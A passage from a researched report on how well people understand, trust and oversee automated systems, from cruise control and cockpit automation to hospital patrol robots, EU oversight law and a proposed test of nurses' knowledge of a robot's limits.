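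Many of these owners recognized gaps in their knowledge. Almost a third of those with ACC said they weren't sure whether theirs worked in stop-and-go traffic. More than a quarter of those with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, weren't sure whether they could use it without ACC. People may find it easier to admit ignorance on questions like these, which asked about one feature of their own car and offered "not sure" as an answer, than when they rate their overall understanding.

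The sample consisted of paid volunteers from an online platform, so the exact percentages may not hold for all drivers, but earlier work had similar results. Mason and colleagues cite research by DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), in which ACC owners answered 52 per cent of questions about it correctly and non-owners 47 per cent. The two groups differed little in what they knew about its limits. Mason and colleagues also cite a survey of 223 owners, in which three quarters said the dealership had trained them. Only one in six of those described the training as formal, and the rest had received an overview from a salesperson who didn't go into detail.

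### Learning from failures

Ordinary driving teaches people little about the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC), because the vehicle in front is usually a normal car in the middle of the lane. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, tried to speed up learning by exposing 16 novices to more of the exceptions. Each drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, and met five situations per drive.

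For both groups, three of the five were fairly common situations that ACC can't handle, such as a line of slow traffic or a group of cyclists. For one group the other two were harmless, such as a billboard or a bridge. The other group got two rarer problems instead, such as a car straddling two lanes or a cement truck whose shape ACC might not recognize.

Scores on a 54-item questionnaire improved over the four drives in both groups. The group that met rare problems averaged 8.1 and the other group 5.8. The group that didn't meet them took four drives to reach the level the other had reached after one. The researchers report p < 0.001, but they seem to have counted each driver's four questionnaires as if they came from different people. Counting each driver once gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference probably isn't due to chance.

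It is less certain that the difference was in knowledge, because the score mixes accuracy with confidence, as in Huang and colleagues' driving study. Pradhan and colleagues scored how firmly a driver gave each answer, from −5 for firmly wrong to 5 for firmly right, and multiplied this by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high confidence, except that they multiplied wrong answers given with high confidence by 6. A driver who gave every right answer with a firmness of 4 would score 4 at low confidence, 8 at medium and 12 at high. Two groups with identical knowledge could therefore differ by more than 2.3 points just because one was more confident.

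The group that faced rare problems also faced more problems in total, 20 against 12, so the number of problems may have mattered more than their rarity. Despite its better scores, this group switched ACC off in only about 16 per cent of the common problem situations, compared with 26 per cent for the other group. The researchers could not tell whether these drivers had come to see the common situations as less risky or had some other reason.

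Drivers can learn from an automated car's failures without being put in danger, for example when the car fails to recognize something in the next lane. In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021), 18 young drivers used a simulated car that steered and kept its distance by itself. Some of them saw a display that drew a box around every vehicle the car had recognized. It drew no box around motorcycles or traffic cones, most of which appeared where they posed no danger.

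After two drives, people with the display disagreed more strongly than the others that the car could recognize things other than vehicles (p = 0.045). Their answers about motorcycles differed even more clearly from the others'. But they did not react faster when they had to take over, and some said they had been looking at the display at that moment. A display that teaches people about a machine's limits may be better suited to training than to moments when they have to act.

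### Pilots and the flight management system

Airline pilots train for each type of aircraft they fly and return to the simulator for regular checks. In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what these pilots knew about the flight management system, a computer that can guide the aircraft for most of the flight once the pilots have entered a route, altitudes and speeds. The system has many modes. During a descent, for example, one mode may hold a certain speed while another holds a certain rate of descent. The system also changes modes by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude.

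*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (Sarter and Woods, 1992) draws on pilots' reports of problems with the automation and observations of crews learning to use it. Pilots became good at standard tasks, but even those with considerable experience sometimes lost track of what the automation was doing and had gaps in their understanding of how its modes worked together.

In a second study, published in 1994, 20 experienced pilots flew a simulated trip with events chosen to reveal such gaps. In one event, they had to abandon a take-off while the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was switched on. A pilot in this situation must disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull back the throttle levers, because otherwise it can push the levers forward again. Many pilots handled this incorrectly. Most of the difficulties in the study arose in unusual situations with little time to think.

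If Sarter and Woods had tested these pilots only on a routine flight, they would have concluded that the pilots understood the system. The pilots had little reason to doubt their own understanding, because they tended to rely on a few modes and methods they knew well. This is a safe way to fly, but it keeps pilots from learning what the other modes do.

The pilots' own reports were still useful, because Sarter and Woods asked about particular problems. A pilot who says "it levelled off and I don't know why" has identified a gap in his knowledge, even if he rates his understanding of the system as good. The 2026 survey of drivers included a similar question, and about one in seven owners said ACC had done something they did not expect. Reports like these leave out gaps that pilots and drivers have not yet discovered.

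### Knowing the machine and knowing the situation

A driver may know that ACC can miss motorcycles and still not notice a motorcycle ahead. She then lacks situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them at the moment. Most researchers use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: noticing the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. A good mental model helps with the second and third levels, but the driver still has to watch the road.

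Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to test situation awareness. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the driver questions, such as how far away the car in front is, whether the gap is closing and whether the driver will soon need to brake. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. The method works poorly outside a simulator because researchers can't pause real traffic.

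The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves after the task instead. In its short form, they rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of their attention (D), and how much attention they had to give (S). The score is

SART = U − (D − S).

A driver who rates these at 5, 5 and 4 gets a score of 4. If she switches on ACC and the drive feels easy enough that she lowers D to 2, her score rises to 7, even though she hasn't claimed to understand the traffic any better. So automation can raise SART scores just by making a task feel less demanding.

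In a 1998 comparison by Endsley and colleagues, SART scores were unrelated to SAGAT scores but closely related to how confident people were in their awareness. *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), a meta-analysis by Endsley, pooled the studies that had used both kinds of measure. The two often disagreed, and people's ratings of their awareness were a poor guide to how much they knew about the situation.

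Part of this disagreement comes from the SART formula, which combines understanding with attention and demand. A defender of SART could fairly object that it was never meant to measure knowledge alone. But there is reason to expect a poor match even if it did, because a driver who has not seen a motorcycle cannot lower her rating on account of it. The worst failures of awareness therefore don't show up in self-ratings. Someone who has noticed a great deal may even feel less aware, because she knows how much is going on.

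### What carries over to robots

Drivers can get a licence without understanding adaptive cruise control (ACC), and those in these studies had mostly taught themselves to use it. The ward staff also had little formal training, with one tutorial followed by weeks of practice. In both groups, confidence rose clearly with use, while knowledge rose little or not at all. Even pilots, who have years of training and regular checks, had gaps in their knowledge that routine flights never revealed, so nurses are unlikely to close theirs by answering alerts.

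The nurses also get less feedback than drivers, who can see through the windscreen that the car isn't slowing down. But nurses rarely have to react within seconds, so they have time to look something up or check in person. Slow reactions, the main harm in the simulator studies, matter less on a ward than failing to suspect a problem.

We can learn little from the driver studies about whether people understand a robot's objective. Drivers set the speed and the gap themselves, so they know what ACC is meant to do, but they misjudge what it can detect. The flight management system is more like a robot in this respect. Pilots also chose its overall goal, but its mode determined which target it was pursuing at that moment, and the mode could change without a command. R5 switched between its drives in the same way, and people without the display couldn't see when it switched.

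A hospital could use both the rare cases and the frozen simulation. Staff could practise with a trolley in an open doorway and with a colleague lying where the robot's sensors can't reach, which costs nothing and endangers nobody. Then, during an ordinary night, a researcher could stop a nurse in the corridor, ask which rooms the robot has checked since midnight and in which of them its alarms are switched off, and compare her answers with the robot's log.

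## Does trust follow what people know or what they think they know?

A nurse deciding whether to check a room herself or leave it to a robot may rely on what she knows about the robot or on how well she thinks she knows it. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that how well people think they understand a robot mainly affects how much they trust it, while how well they actually understand it mainly affects how well they work with it. They offered this as a proposal for later research and did not measure trust on the ward.

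### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is behavior, and it depends on more than trust. A nurse may trust the robot but still check every room because the hospital requires it, or she may distrust it but let it check the rooms because two colleagues are off sick.

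People rely on a machine appropriately when they depend on it where it does better than they would, and not where it does worse. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses "overtrust" and "undertrust" for trust that is too high or too low for what the robot can do. Lee and See noted that trust can also be too coarse. A nurse who trusts a robot equally in every room trusts it too much in the rooms where nobody has switched on its alarms, even if her trust is about right on average.

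Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the task, which misses any changes during it, according to *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021). *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on robots and characters that people find creepy, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that looked at behaviour. None of the seven measured trust through behaviour during real interaction with a robot.

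How trust is measured can change the result. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing a task of their own. At first, those who had received an explanation of the robot's behaviour attended more to their own task, which suggests that they trusted the robot more. The difference faded as both groups saw more of the robot. People's survey answers did not show these changes in trust.

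### Making a robot easier to understand

Several experiments have varied how understandable a robot is and then asked people about trust. Angelopoulos and colleagues varied how well a robot explained itself, how clear its intentions were and how predictable it was, and each affected people's trust in its performance. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people shared control with a robot that communicated its plans through images or sound. They said they understood the plan better and trusted the robot more when it used images (p = 0.001 for both).

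In Edmonds, Gao and colleagues' *A tale of two explanations*, a robot learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. Inverse, a news site, reports that 150 students saw different explanations of the robot's actions and rated their trust, and that some explanations produced more trust than others.

Because the researchers controlled what people saw, these experiments are good evidence that how a robot communicates can change how much people say they trust it. They can't show whether trust rose because people knew more or because they thought they did, since a clear explanation may have both effects.

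Transparency does not always raise trust. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a healthcare robot that contradicted what a person remembered. Making the robot more or less transparent and sociable had no significant effect on any of five trust scales, and the result for perceived competence was far from significant (p = 0.96). When a robot disputes someone's memory, that person may care more about which of them is right than about how the robot reached its answer.

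*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) comes closer to separating trust from performance. People went on three missions with a robot that reported whether places were safe. One version was always right, and another was right 80 per cent of the time because its faulty camera made it call some dangerous places safe. The robot gave its confidence or its sensor readings to explain its reports, or gave no explanation. Its ability and its explanations affected stated trust, how often people followed its advice and how often they decided correctly. With the faulty robot, people who got better explanations made better decisions, presumably because they could tell which reports to doubt. But good decisions are only indirect evidence of what people knew.

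Gebellí and colleagues mention one robot study, *Questioning the Robot* by Kontogiorgos and Shah (2025), that recorded trust, how well people understood the robot, and how well they thought they understood it. Gebellí and colleagues report that the study used the two measures of understanding to complement each other and did not examine the difference between them. The most detailed evidence therefore comes from AI systems without a body.

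### Does felt understanding carry the effect?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of how AI systems had made predictions, such as a patient's risk of dying. Everyone saw each chart twice, once by itself and once with a text about it written by a language model. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they felt they understood how the system worked and how much they trusted its prediction. With the text, felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

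The researchers then estimated how much of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in felt understanding. People whose felt understanding rose one point more than others' tended to gain 0.68 points more in trust. Felt understanding rose by 0.35 points on average, which accounts for 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.24 points of trust. Trust rose by 0.26 points in total, and the remaining 0.02 was too small to distinguish from zero.

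We would expect this result if felt understanding produced the trust, but other causes could explain it too. A pleasant, fluent text could have raised both ratings directly, or people who trusted the prediction more could have concluded that they understood it. Truss and colleagues varied the text but only measured felt understanding, so they acknowledge that their analysis does not establish the mechanism.

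The texts also gave people reasons for trust that had little to do with understanding. The text about faulty circuit boards mentioned that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. People's sense of understanding also rose most in this case. Nobody tested what people had learned, so we don't know whether they had better grounds for trust than before.

Eiband and colleagues' diet-app experiment comes closer to changing only how well people think they understand, because its empty explanations gave them nothing to learn. The researchers concluded that empty explanations may produce about as much stated trust as real ones, though the groups were very small. The bogus Eurovision explanations, by contrast, made people follow the AI less.

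### A study with all three measures

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured trust, reliance and both kinds of understanding. In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right about seven of the ten.

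The table shows how four results correlated with felt understanding, actual understanding and stated trust among the 245 people who received explanations. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings or scores tended to show less of the behaviour.

| | Agreed with the AI | Decided correctly | Switched to the AI when it alone was right | Kept their own answer when they alone were right |
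|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Actual understanding | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.30 |
| Stated trust | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The second column fits the hypothesis, because actual understanding was related to good decisions and felt understanding was not. The first column fits it less well. People who felt they understood agreed with the AI more, but people who scored well on actual understanding agreed with it even more. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance.

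Part of this may come from how He and colleagues measured actual understanding. They asked people to name the three facts about an applicant that had most influenced their own decision, then compared these with the facts the AI weighted most heavily. Someone who knew that the AI gave little weight to income, but thought it should count, would score lower for naming it. People who adopted the AI's reasons would score well and also agree with it, which would raise their accuracy because the AI was right more often than people were alone.

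The measure of felt understanding is also imperfect. People reported whether the explanations had improved or reinforced their understanding, so someone who already understood could say no. Felt understanding may also reflect personality. People who generally trust automation reported more felt understanding (r = 0.34) and much more trust in this AI (r = 0.77), but their actual understanding was not significantly better (r = 0.11). Even if felt understanding had no effect on trust, this general tendency to trust automation would produce a correlation of about 0.34 × 0.77 = 0.26 between them.

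All these figures are correlations. For evidence about causes, we have to compare the groups that saw different explanations.

| | No explanations | Menu of explanations | Scripted chat | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched when the AI alone was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when they alone were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
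| Decided correctly | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

A second scripted chat, which steered people towards the facts they themselves had relied on, gave similar results to the first. All the explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so the share of correct decisions barely changed.

People followed the AI's advice much more often, but their stated trust did not rise in the same way. Of the three trust scales, only the one about whether the AI was understandable and predictable differed significantly between groups, and that scale comes close to measuring felt understanding itself. General trust and belief in the AI's competence did not change significantly, so measuring trust only by questionnaire would have missed most of the effect.

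The group with the language model, GPT-4, had the poorest actual understanding of the groups with explanations, and was the least likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth. That is possible, but this group did not report more trust than the others with explanations. The researchers also recruited it later, as a follow-up, so comparisons with it are weaker than those between the randomly assigned groups. Each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice, so these percentages are rough for every group.

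### Four combinations

People's trust in a robot may depend on how well they think they understand it, while whether that trust is deserved may depend on how well they actually understand it. If so, people on the ward should behave differently under each of the four combinations of high or low perceived and actual understanding.

| | She knows the robot well | She knows the robot poorly |
|---|---|---|
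| **She feels that she understands it** | Relies on it where it works and checks elsewhere | Overreliance: leaves rooms unchecked that the robot doesn't cover |
| **She feels that she doesn't** | Underreliance: repeats checks that the robot does well | Checks everything or asks, unless she has another reason to trust it |

Whether a knowledgeable and confident nurse makes the fewest mistakes depends on what she knows. In the loan study, people with better actual understanding were no more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. They knew which facts influenced the AI's answers, which is different from knowing when it fails. Gaspar and colleagues' strong group of drivers had learned the limits of cruise control and switched it off sooner when it failed to react.

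People who are confident but know little would be expected to rely on a robot too much. In the AAA Foundation's survey, such drivers used cruise control and lane keeping the most, but this doesn't show that they used the systems in the wrong places. In the loan study, the language-model group understood poorly and relied too much, but the study doesn't show that its members felt they understood more than other people did. I know of no robot study that identifies confident people who know little and then observes them relying on the robot where it fails.

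Underconfidence gets less attention, but it can also do harm. Suppose a missed fall is as bad as 500 unnecessary visits to a room. A nurse should then visit whenever the chance of an undetected fall is above 1 in 500. If she knows the robot well enough to put the chance at 1 in 1,000, but doubts herself and acts as if it were 1 in 200, she will make an unnecessary visit and perhaps wake the patient. If she does this all night, the robot saves her no work, and she may reasonably stop using it. Gebellí and colleagues also point out that people who understand more than they think may miss out on satisfaction and confidence.

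There is some evidence that people intervene needlessly, but it doesn't show that they do so because they doubt their own knowledge. Many people in Huang, Bhatia and colleagues' Pong experiment would still have taken over after seeing the program make the right move. In the loan study, people without explanations kept their wrong answer about two thirds of the time when the AI was right. Neither study established that these people understood the system well. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), five people thought they had seen a fault in a two-armed factory robot that was working correctly. A supervisor who sees faults that aren't there may also step in needlessly, even if she is sure of her judgement.

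Someone who knows little and realizes it would be expected to be careful. The ward staff were in this position before the tutorial, when their scores and ratings were both low. But people can rely on a machine without believing they understand it, as airline passengers do.

### Trust without a claim to understand

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech published an experiment in which a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" guided 26 participants to a meeting room. It performed poorly for half of them. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded a few minutes later, all 26 followed the robot to get out, although they could have left the way they came in. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they had entered.

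Felt understanding doesn't easily explain this, since people who had just watched the robot go wrong had little reason to think they could predict it, though nobody asked them whether they thought so. They may have followed the robot because of its label, or because they had seconds to decide and no better guidance. The experiment varied the robot's earlier performance, so it is evidence that a recent failure need not stop people from following. But only 13 people saw the failure, so the result is compatible with up to a fifth of people in general refusing.

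Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) found a similar split between opinion and behaviour in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Visitors to a house met a robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as pour orange juice on a plant. People considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Politeness or curiosity may explain their compliance better than trust does.

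People usually report less trust in a robot after it fails. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's success at construction-style tasks quickly raised trust, a failure cut it sharply, and an apology restored only part of it. The factory-robot study found no significant difference in rated trustworthiness between faulty and working robots, but with fewer than 20 participants, it could easily have missed a real difference.

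Trust also depends on a robot's reputation and manner. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) gave 80 people a robot adviser that was either competent or often wrong, and either attentive or inattentive. Most people distrusted the incompetent, inattentive robot, but 30 per cent, probably about six people, still expressed high trust in it. One of them thought it was probably right because it was "very technological". *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review, reports that people also trust robots more for their appearance and human-like features.

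People's sense that they understand a robot is therefore at most one source of their trust in it. Even if a hospital corrected every nurse's overconfidence about how well they understood the patrol robot, some might still rely on it too much because it looked advanced or hadn't yet failed.

### What happens when the illusion breaks?

Gebellí and colleagues warn that if people suddenly lose a strong illusion of understanding, they may become frustrated, distrust the robot and stop using it. They therefore advise that, from the start, how well people think they understand the robot should be kept close to how well they actually do. Nothing that happened on the ward tested this prediction.

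The nearest evidence is the drop in trust after a robot fails. One person in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* reported losing all confidence in the robot once it got something wrong. But people learn from a failure both that the robot is less capable than they thought and that they had misjudged it, and the first alone is a good reason to trust it less. Without a new failure, Chromik and colleagues dispelled people's illusion that they understood an AI by showing them how badly they had predicted it. However, the published ratings of understanding don't show whether those people would have stopped using it.

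In the loan study, people who chatted with the language model became more confident in their final decisions over the first cases, then less confident. He and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that people later corrected. The group still agreed with the AI 89 per cent of the time over all ten cases, so fading confidence did not lead people to reject its advice altogether. However, the decline was gradual, whereas the warning is about a sudden loss.

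To test the warning, researchers could let staff use the ward robot for a month and then tell half of them, chosen at random, how it really detects closed doors. The robot would behave as before, so any fall in trust would come from what people had learned about the robot and about their own mistake. A nurse who then looks behind the trolley when she gets a closed-door alert trusts the robot less but relies on it more sensibly. The warning would be right only if she also began to ignore the fall alarms, since what she learned about doors is no reason to doubt them.

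## What does a person need to know to oversee a robot?

If the hospital lets the patrol robot take over some of the night checks, a nurse will have to oversee it. Overseeing a robot means noticing that it is about to do something wrong, knowing how to respond, and being able to respond in time. Failing to act also counts as doing something wrong, as when the robot rolls past a room where a patient is lying on the floor.

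| Step | What the nurse needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | What the robot is trying to do, what it cannot detect, and what it will do next | The alarms for one room are off, so the lack of an alert from there means nothing |
| Choosing a response | What each control does, and what else will change if she uses it | Stopping the robot also stops its checks on every other room |
| Acting in time | How long she has, and whether she may act without asking anyone | A patient who is already standing may fall within seconds |

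Acting in time depends less on what the nurse knows than on where she is and what else she has to do. But she can't act on a problem she hasn't noticed. Suppose she notices 60 per cent of the robot's failures, chooses the right response to 90 per cent of those, and acts in time on 90 per cent of the ones she responds to correctly. She prevents 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49 per cent, of the harm. If she always chose the right response and acted in time, she would still prevent only 60 per cent.

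### What European law requires

Several countries require a person to be involved in decisions that AI systems make or support. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, but describes their rules as less specific than the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in products and some AI used in areas such as employment and education.

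*Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's page, requires a provider to supply such a system in a way that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The provider must also enable them to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. The article doesn't mention how quickly an overseer must be able to respond.

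The Commission's original proposal set a higher standard, requiring overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations (Berkman Klein Center, *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, 2021). Few people could meet that standard for a learned agent, so changing "fully" to "properly" was reasonable, but "properly" doesn't specify how much understanding is enough.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system, but not to show that they do. The ward robot's "explain me more" button let staff learn how it detects doors, but many never did. A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

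None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the area they are used in, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

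The Omnibus also softened a more general duty. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently literate in it, and now have to take measures to help them develop that literacy.

Most robots will come under Article 14 only indirectly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards, an amendment moved the rules for high-risk AI in machinery into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add requirements to that regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A high-risk robot sold as a medical device would still come under Article 14 directly.

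The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), applies from January 2027 and contains several rules on what people should know about a robot. Where relevant, a machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must tell operators what it is going to do and why "in a comprehensible manner". If it moves around by itself, its supervisor must receive enough information for a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and position, and alerts when something needs attention. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or send it to a safe position.

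Manufacturers must also avoid designs that require an operator to concentrate on monitoring for a long time. This is sensible, because a nurse can't watch a robot all night and do her job. But she then has to know when to look, and alerts can cover only the situations that the designers gave the robot a way to detect.

Neither law requires anyone to test what an overseer understands. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where applicable, to let users test a machine's safety functions, but as for training users, it requires only instructions for this "if necessary". A hospital could therefore try to show compliance with an attendance list from a tutorial or signed statements that staff understand the robot. Neither document would be good evidence of understanding, because on the ward, a tutorial raised people's confidence even on questions it hadn't covered.

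An inspector could still ask for better evidence, since "properly understand" refers to what a person knows, not how she feels about it. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 14 and write the new machinery requirements, and it could use either to specify what evidence would count.

### Can people check a robot's rules?

Engineers sometimes hope to make oversight easier by writing down the rules that a robot must follow. A formal specification states these rules in logic, so that a computer can plan with them and a person can read them. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can use such rules to judge if a robot is safe. The experiment is named after signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about time.

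The robots in the experiment played a simulated game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red opponents, who never moved. A simple specification for a blue robot might be

F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ G[0,40](more than one square from red).

F means "at some time", G means "at all times", the brackets give the period in time steps, and ∧ means "and". The robot must therefore reach the flag by step 20 and keep away from red until step 40. A specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins. This one is not valid, because the robot could satisfy it without ever taking the flag home.

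The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and researchers who work with formal methods. After learning the rules and the notation, they practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, written as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. For every specification, they said whether it guaranteed a win, could not be satisfied by any plan, or allowed plans that lose, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned 67 cents for each right answer.

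On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have averaged 15.

People also made the more dangerous kind of mistake. They usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found a plan that won, when they needed to check whether any plan could lose. A nurse may make the same mistake if she pictures the robot finding a fallen patient and concludes that it will find the next one.

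People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. That figure is small partly because people varied so much in their general confidence. The p-value of 0.005 implies a fairly consistent difference within each person, and probably about 64 per cent of people were surer when they were right. Still, the difference was too small to help a supervisor decide which answers to recheck.

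People who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), though some of them still did badly. The 13 most familiar were very confident, but no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest difference in confidence. Still, its results don't suggest that a hospital could rely on an engineer's confidence that the rules are safe.

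Translating the logic into English didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although people tended to prefer the English version. People therefore struggled mostly to work out what the rules allowed. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

The task was new to all the participants, and Siu and colleagues warn against applying the scores directly to real robots. People who check a robot at work might know how often its rules had failed before, and would have more to lose from a mistake. But the specifications in the study were much simpler than those a real robot would need. Similar biases appear in older studies of people trained in logic. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed one of those studies, they found that people had more trouble recognizing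 behaviour that broke a rule than behaviour that followed it.

Siu and colleagues proposed training people more like auditors, who learn to look for ways rules can fail. In a 2024 follow-up, Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tried to improve people's performance by having them work actively through the material, with or without feedback. Accuracy averaged 65 per cent, but neither version did significantly better than ordinary instruction.

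### Robots controlled by language models

Some newer robots use a language model to decide what to do, so a person may not be able to read the rules they follow. An overseer then has to learn from the robot's behaviour, which can change with the wording of a request and may differ between two attempts at the same task. A test of how well people predict such a robot therefore can't have a single right answer to "What will it do next?" Researchers could run the robot 20 times in the same situation and ask people to predict how often it will complete the task, stop to ask for help, or do something unsafe.

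Research on language models that answer questions gives some reason to expect overconfidence. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated how often such a model was right, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People in that study judged answers, and a robot's actions may be easier to judge. A nurse can see that a robot has dropped a cup, for example, but by then it is too late to prevent the drop.

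### A workable check

A hospital could test the nurses who oversee a robot on the decision they will have to make. Each question describes or shows a situation the nurse hasn't seen before, such as a patient lying behind a bed in a room with its alarms on. She gives the probability that the robot will raise the alert and says whether she would go and look. The hospital finds the right answers by staging the situations with the robot.

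Half of the situations should be beyond what the robot can handle, and the hospital should score these separately. For some questions, the nurse should have to find a failure herself, for example by describing a night when the robot would miss a fall. Gyevnar and Towers suggest software that lets people change a situation until the agent acts differently. A nurse could use it to move the furniture in a simulated room until the robot no longer detects the patient.

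The pass mark should depend on how much harm mistakes would do. For situations that the robot can't handle, the share a nurse must recognize is

1 − (failures the hospital will accept) / (failures that would occur if nobody checked).

Suppose five patients a year fall at night where the robot can't detect them, and the hospital will accept one of these falls going unnoticed every two years. The nurse must then recognize 1 − 0.5/5 = 90 per cent of such situations, assuming she always checks the ones she recognizes. If a mistake could at worst delay the delivery of clean linen, the hospital might accept half of the failures, and she would need to recognize only 50 per cent.

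No short test can measure this share exactly. The table shows how often nurses with different levels of knowledge would correctly answer at least 17 of 20 questions about the robot's limits.

| Share of such situations the nurse recognizes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 95% | 98% |

Nearly everyone who knows little would fail the test, but some people who fall slightly short of the standard would pass. Raising the pass mark to 19 would reduce the chance of passing to 7 per cent for a nurse who knows 80 per cent of the material, but it would also fail six in ten of the nurses who meet the standard. It would be better to give a second set of questions to anyone who scores near the pass mark.

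A nurse who would go and check on the robot in every situation would pass this part of the test without knowing anything about the robot. She would oversee it safely, but it would save her no work. The hospital can detect this with the questions about situations that the robot handles well. It can set a lower pass mark for those questions because a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary walk down the corridor.

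The probabilities show which mistakes matter most. A nurse who wrongly gives the robot a 55 per cent chance of detecting a patient does no harm if she would check anyway, but one who wrongly gives it 95 per cent and would stay at her desk needs to learn that she is wrong before her next night shift. After each question, the hospital should therefore show her what the robot did, and then test her on new situations.

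Thellman and Ziemke's participants predicted a robot's behavior much better after seeing one of their predictions turn out wrong, although feedback didn't clearly help people check specifications. Feedback may work better when it shows people what a robot does than when they must reason about everything its rules allow. The hospital can find out whether feedback helps its staff by comparing their scores on the first and second sets of questions.

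A written test covers noticing and some of the knowledge needed to choose a response. To test the rest, the hospital can hold a drill in which the robot blocks a doorway during an emergency, and time how long the nurse takes to move it. Gyevnar and Towers warn that response times are a noisy measure, so a nurse shouldn't fail because of one slow attempt.

A pass should also apply only to the software version the nurse was tested on. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, so the hospital can record the version next to each result. After an update, the manufacturer could run the old and new versions through the same situations in simulation. Staff would need to retake only the questions whose answers had changed, plus a few others so they couldn't assume every answer was new. If the update changed no answers, a shorter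 test on new situations would help show whether the old questions had missed something.

It is still uncertain whether nurses who pass the test would oversee the robot better, since test scores predicted how soon drivers reacted in only one of the two cruise control studies. The hospital should compare its staff's scores with what they later do, such as whether they visit the rooms where the robot's alarms are off. If the scores don't predict what staff do, the hospital should change the test.

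### Is such a test worth the trouble?

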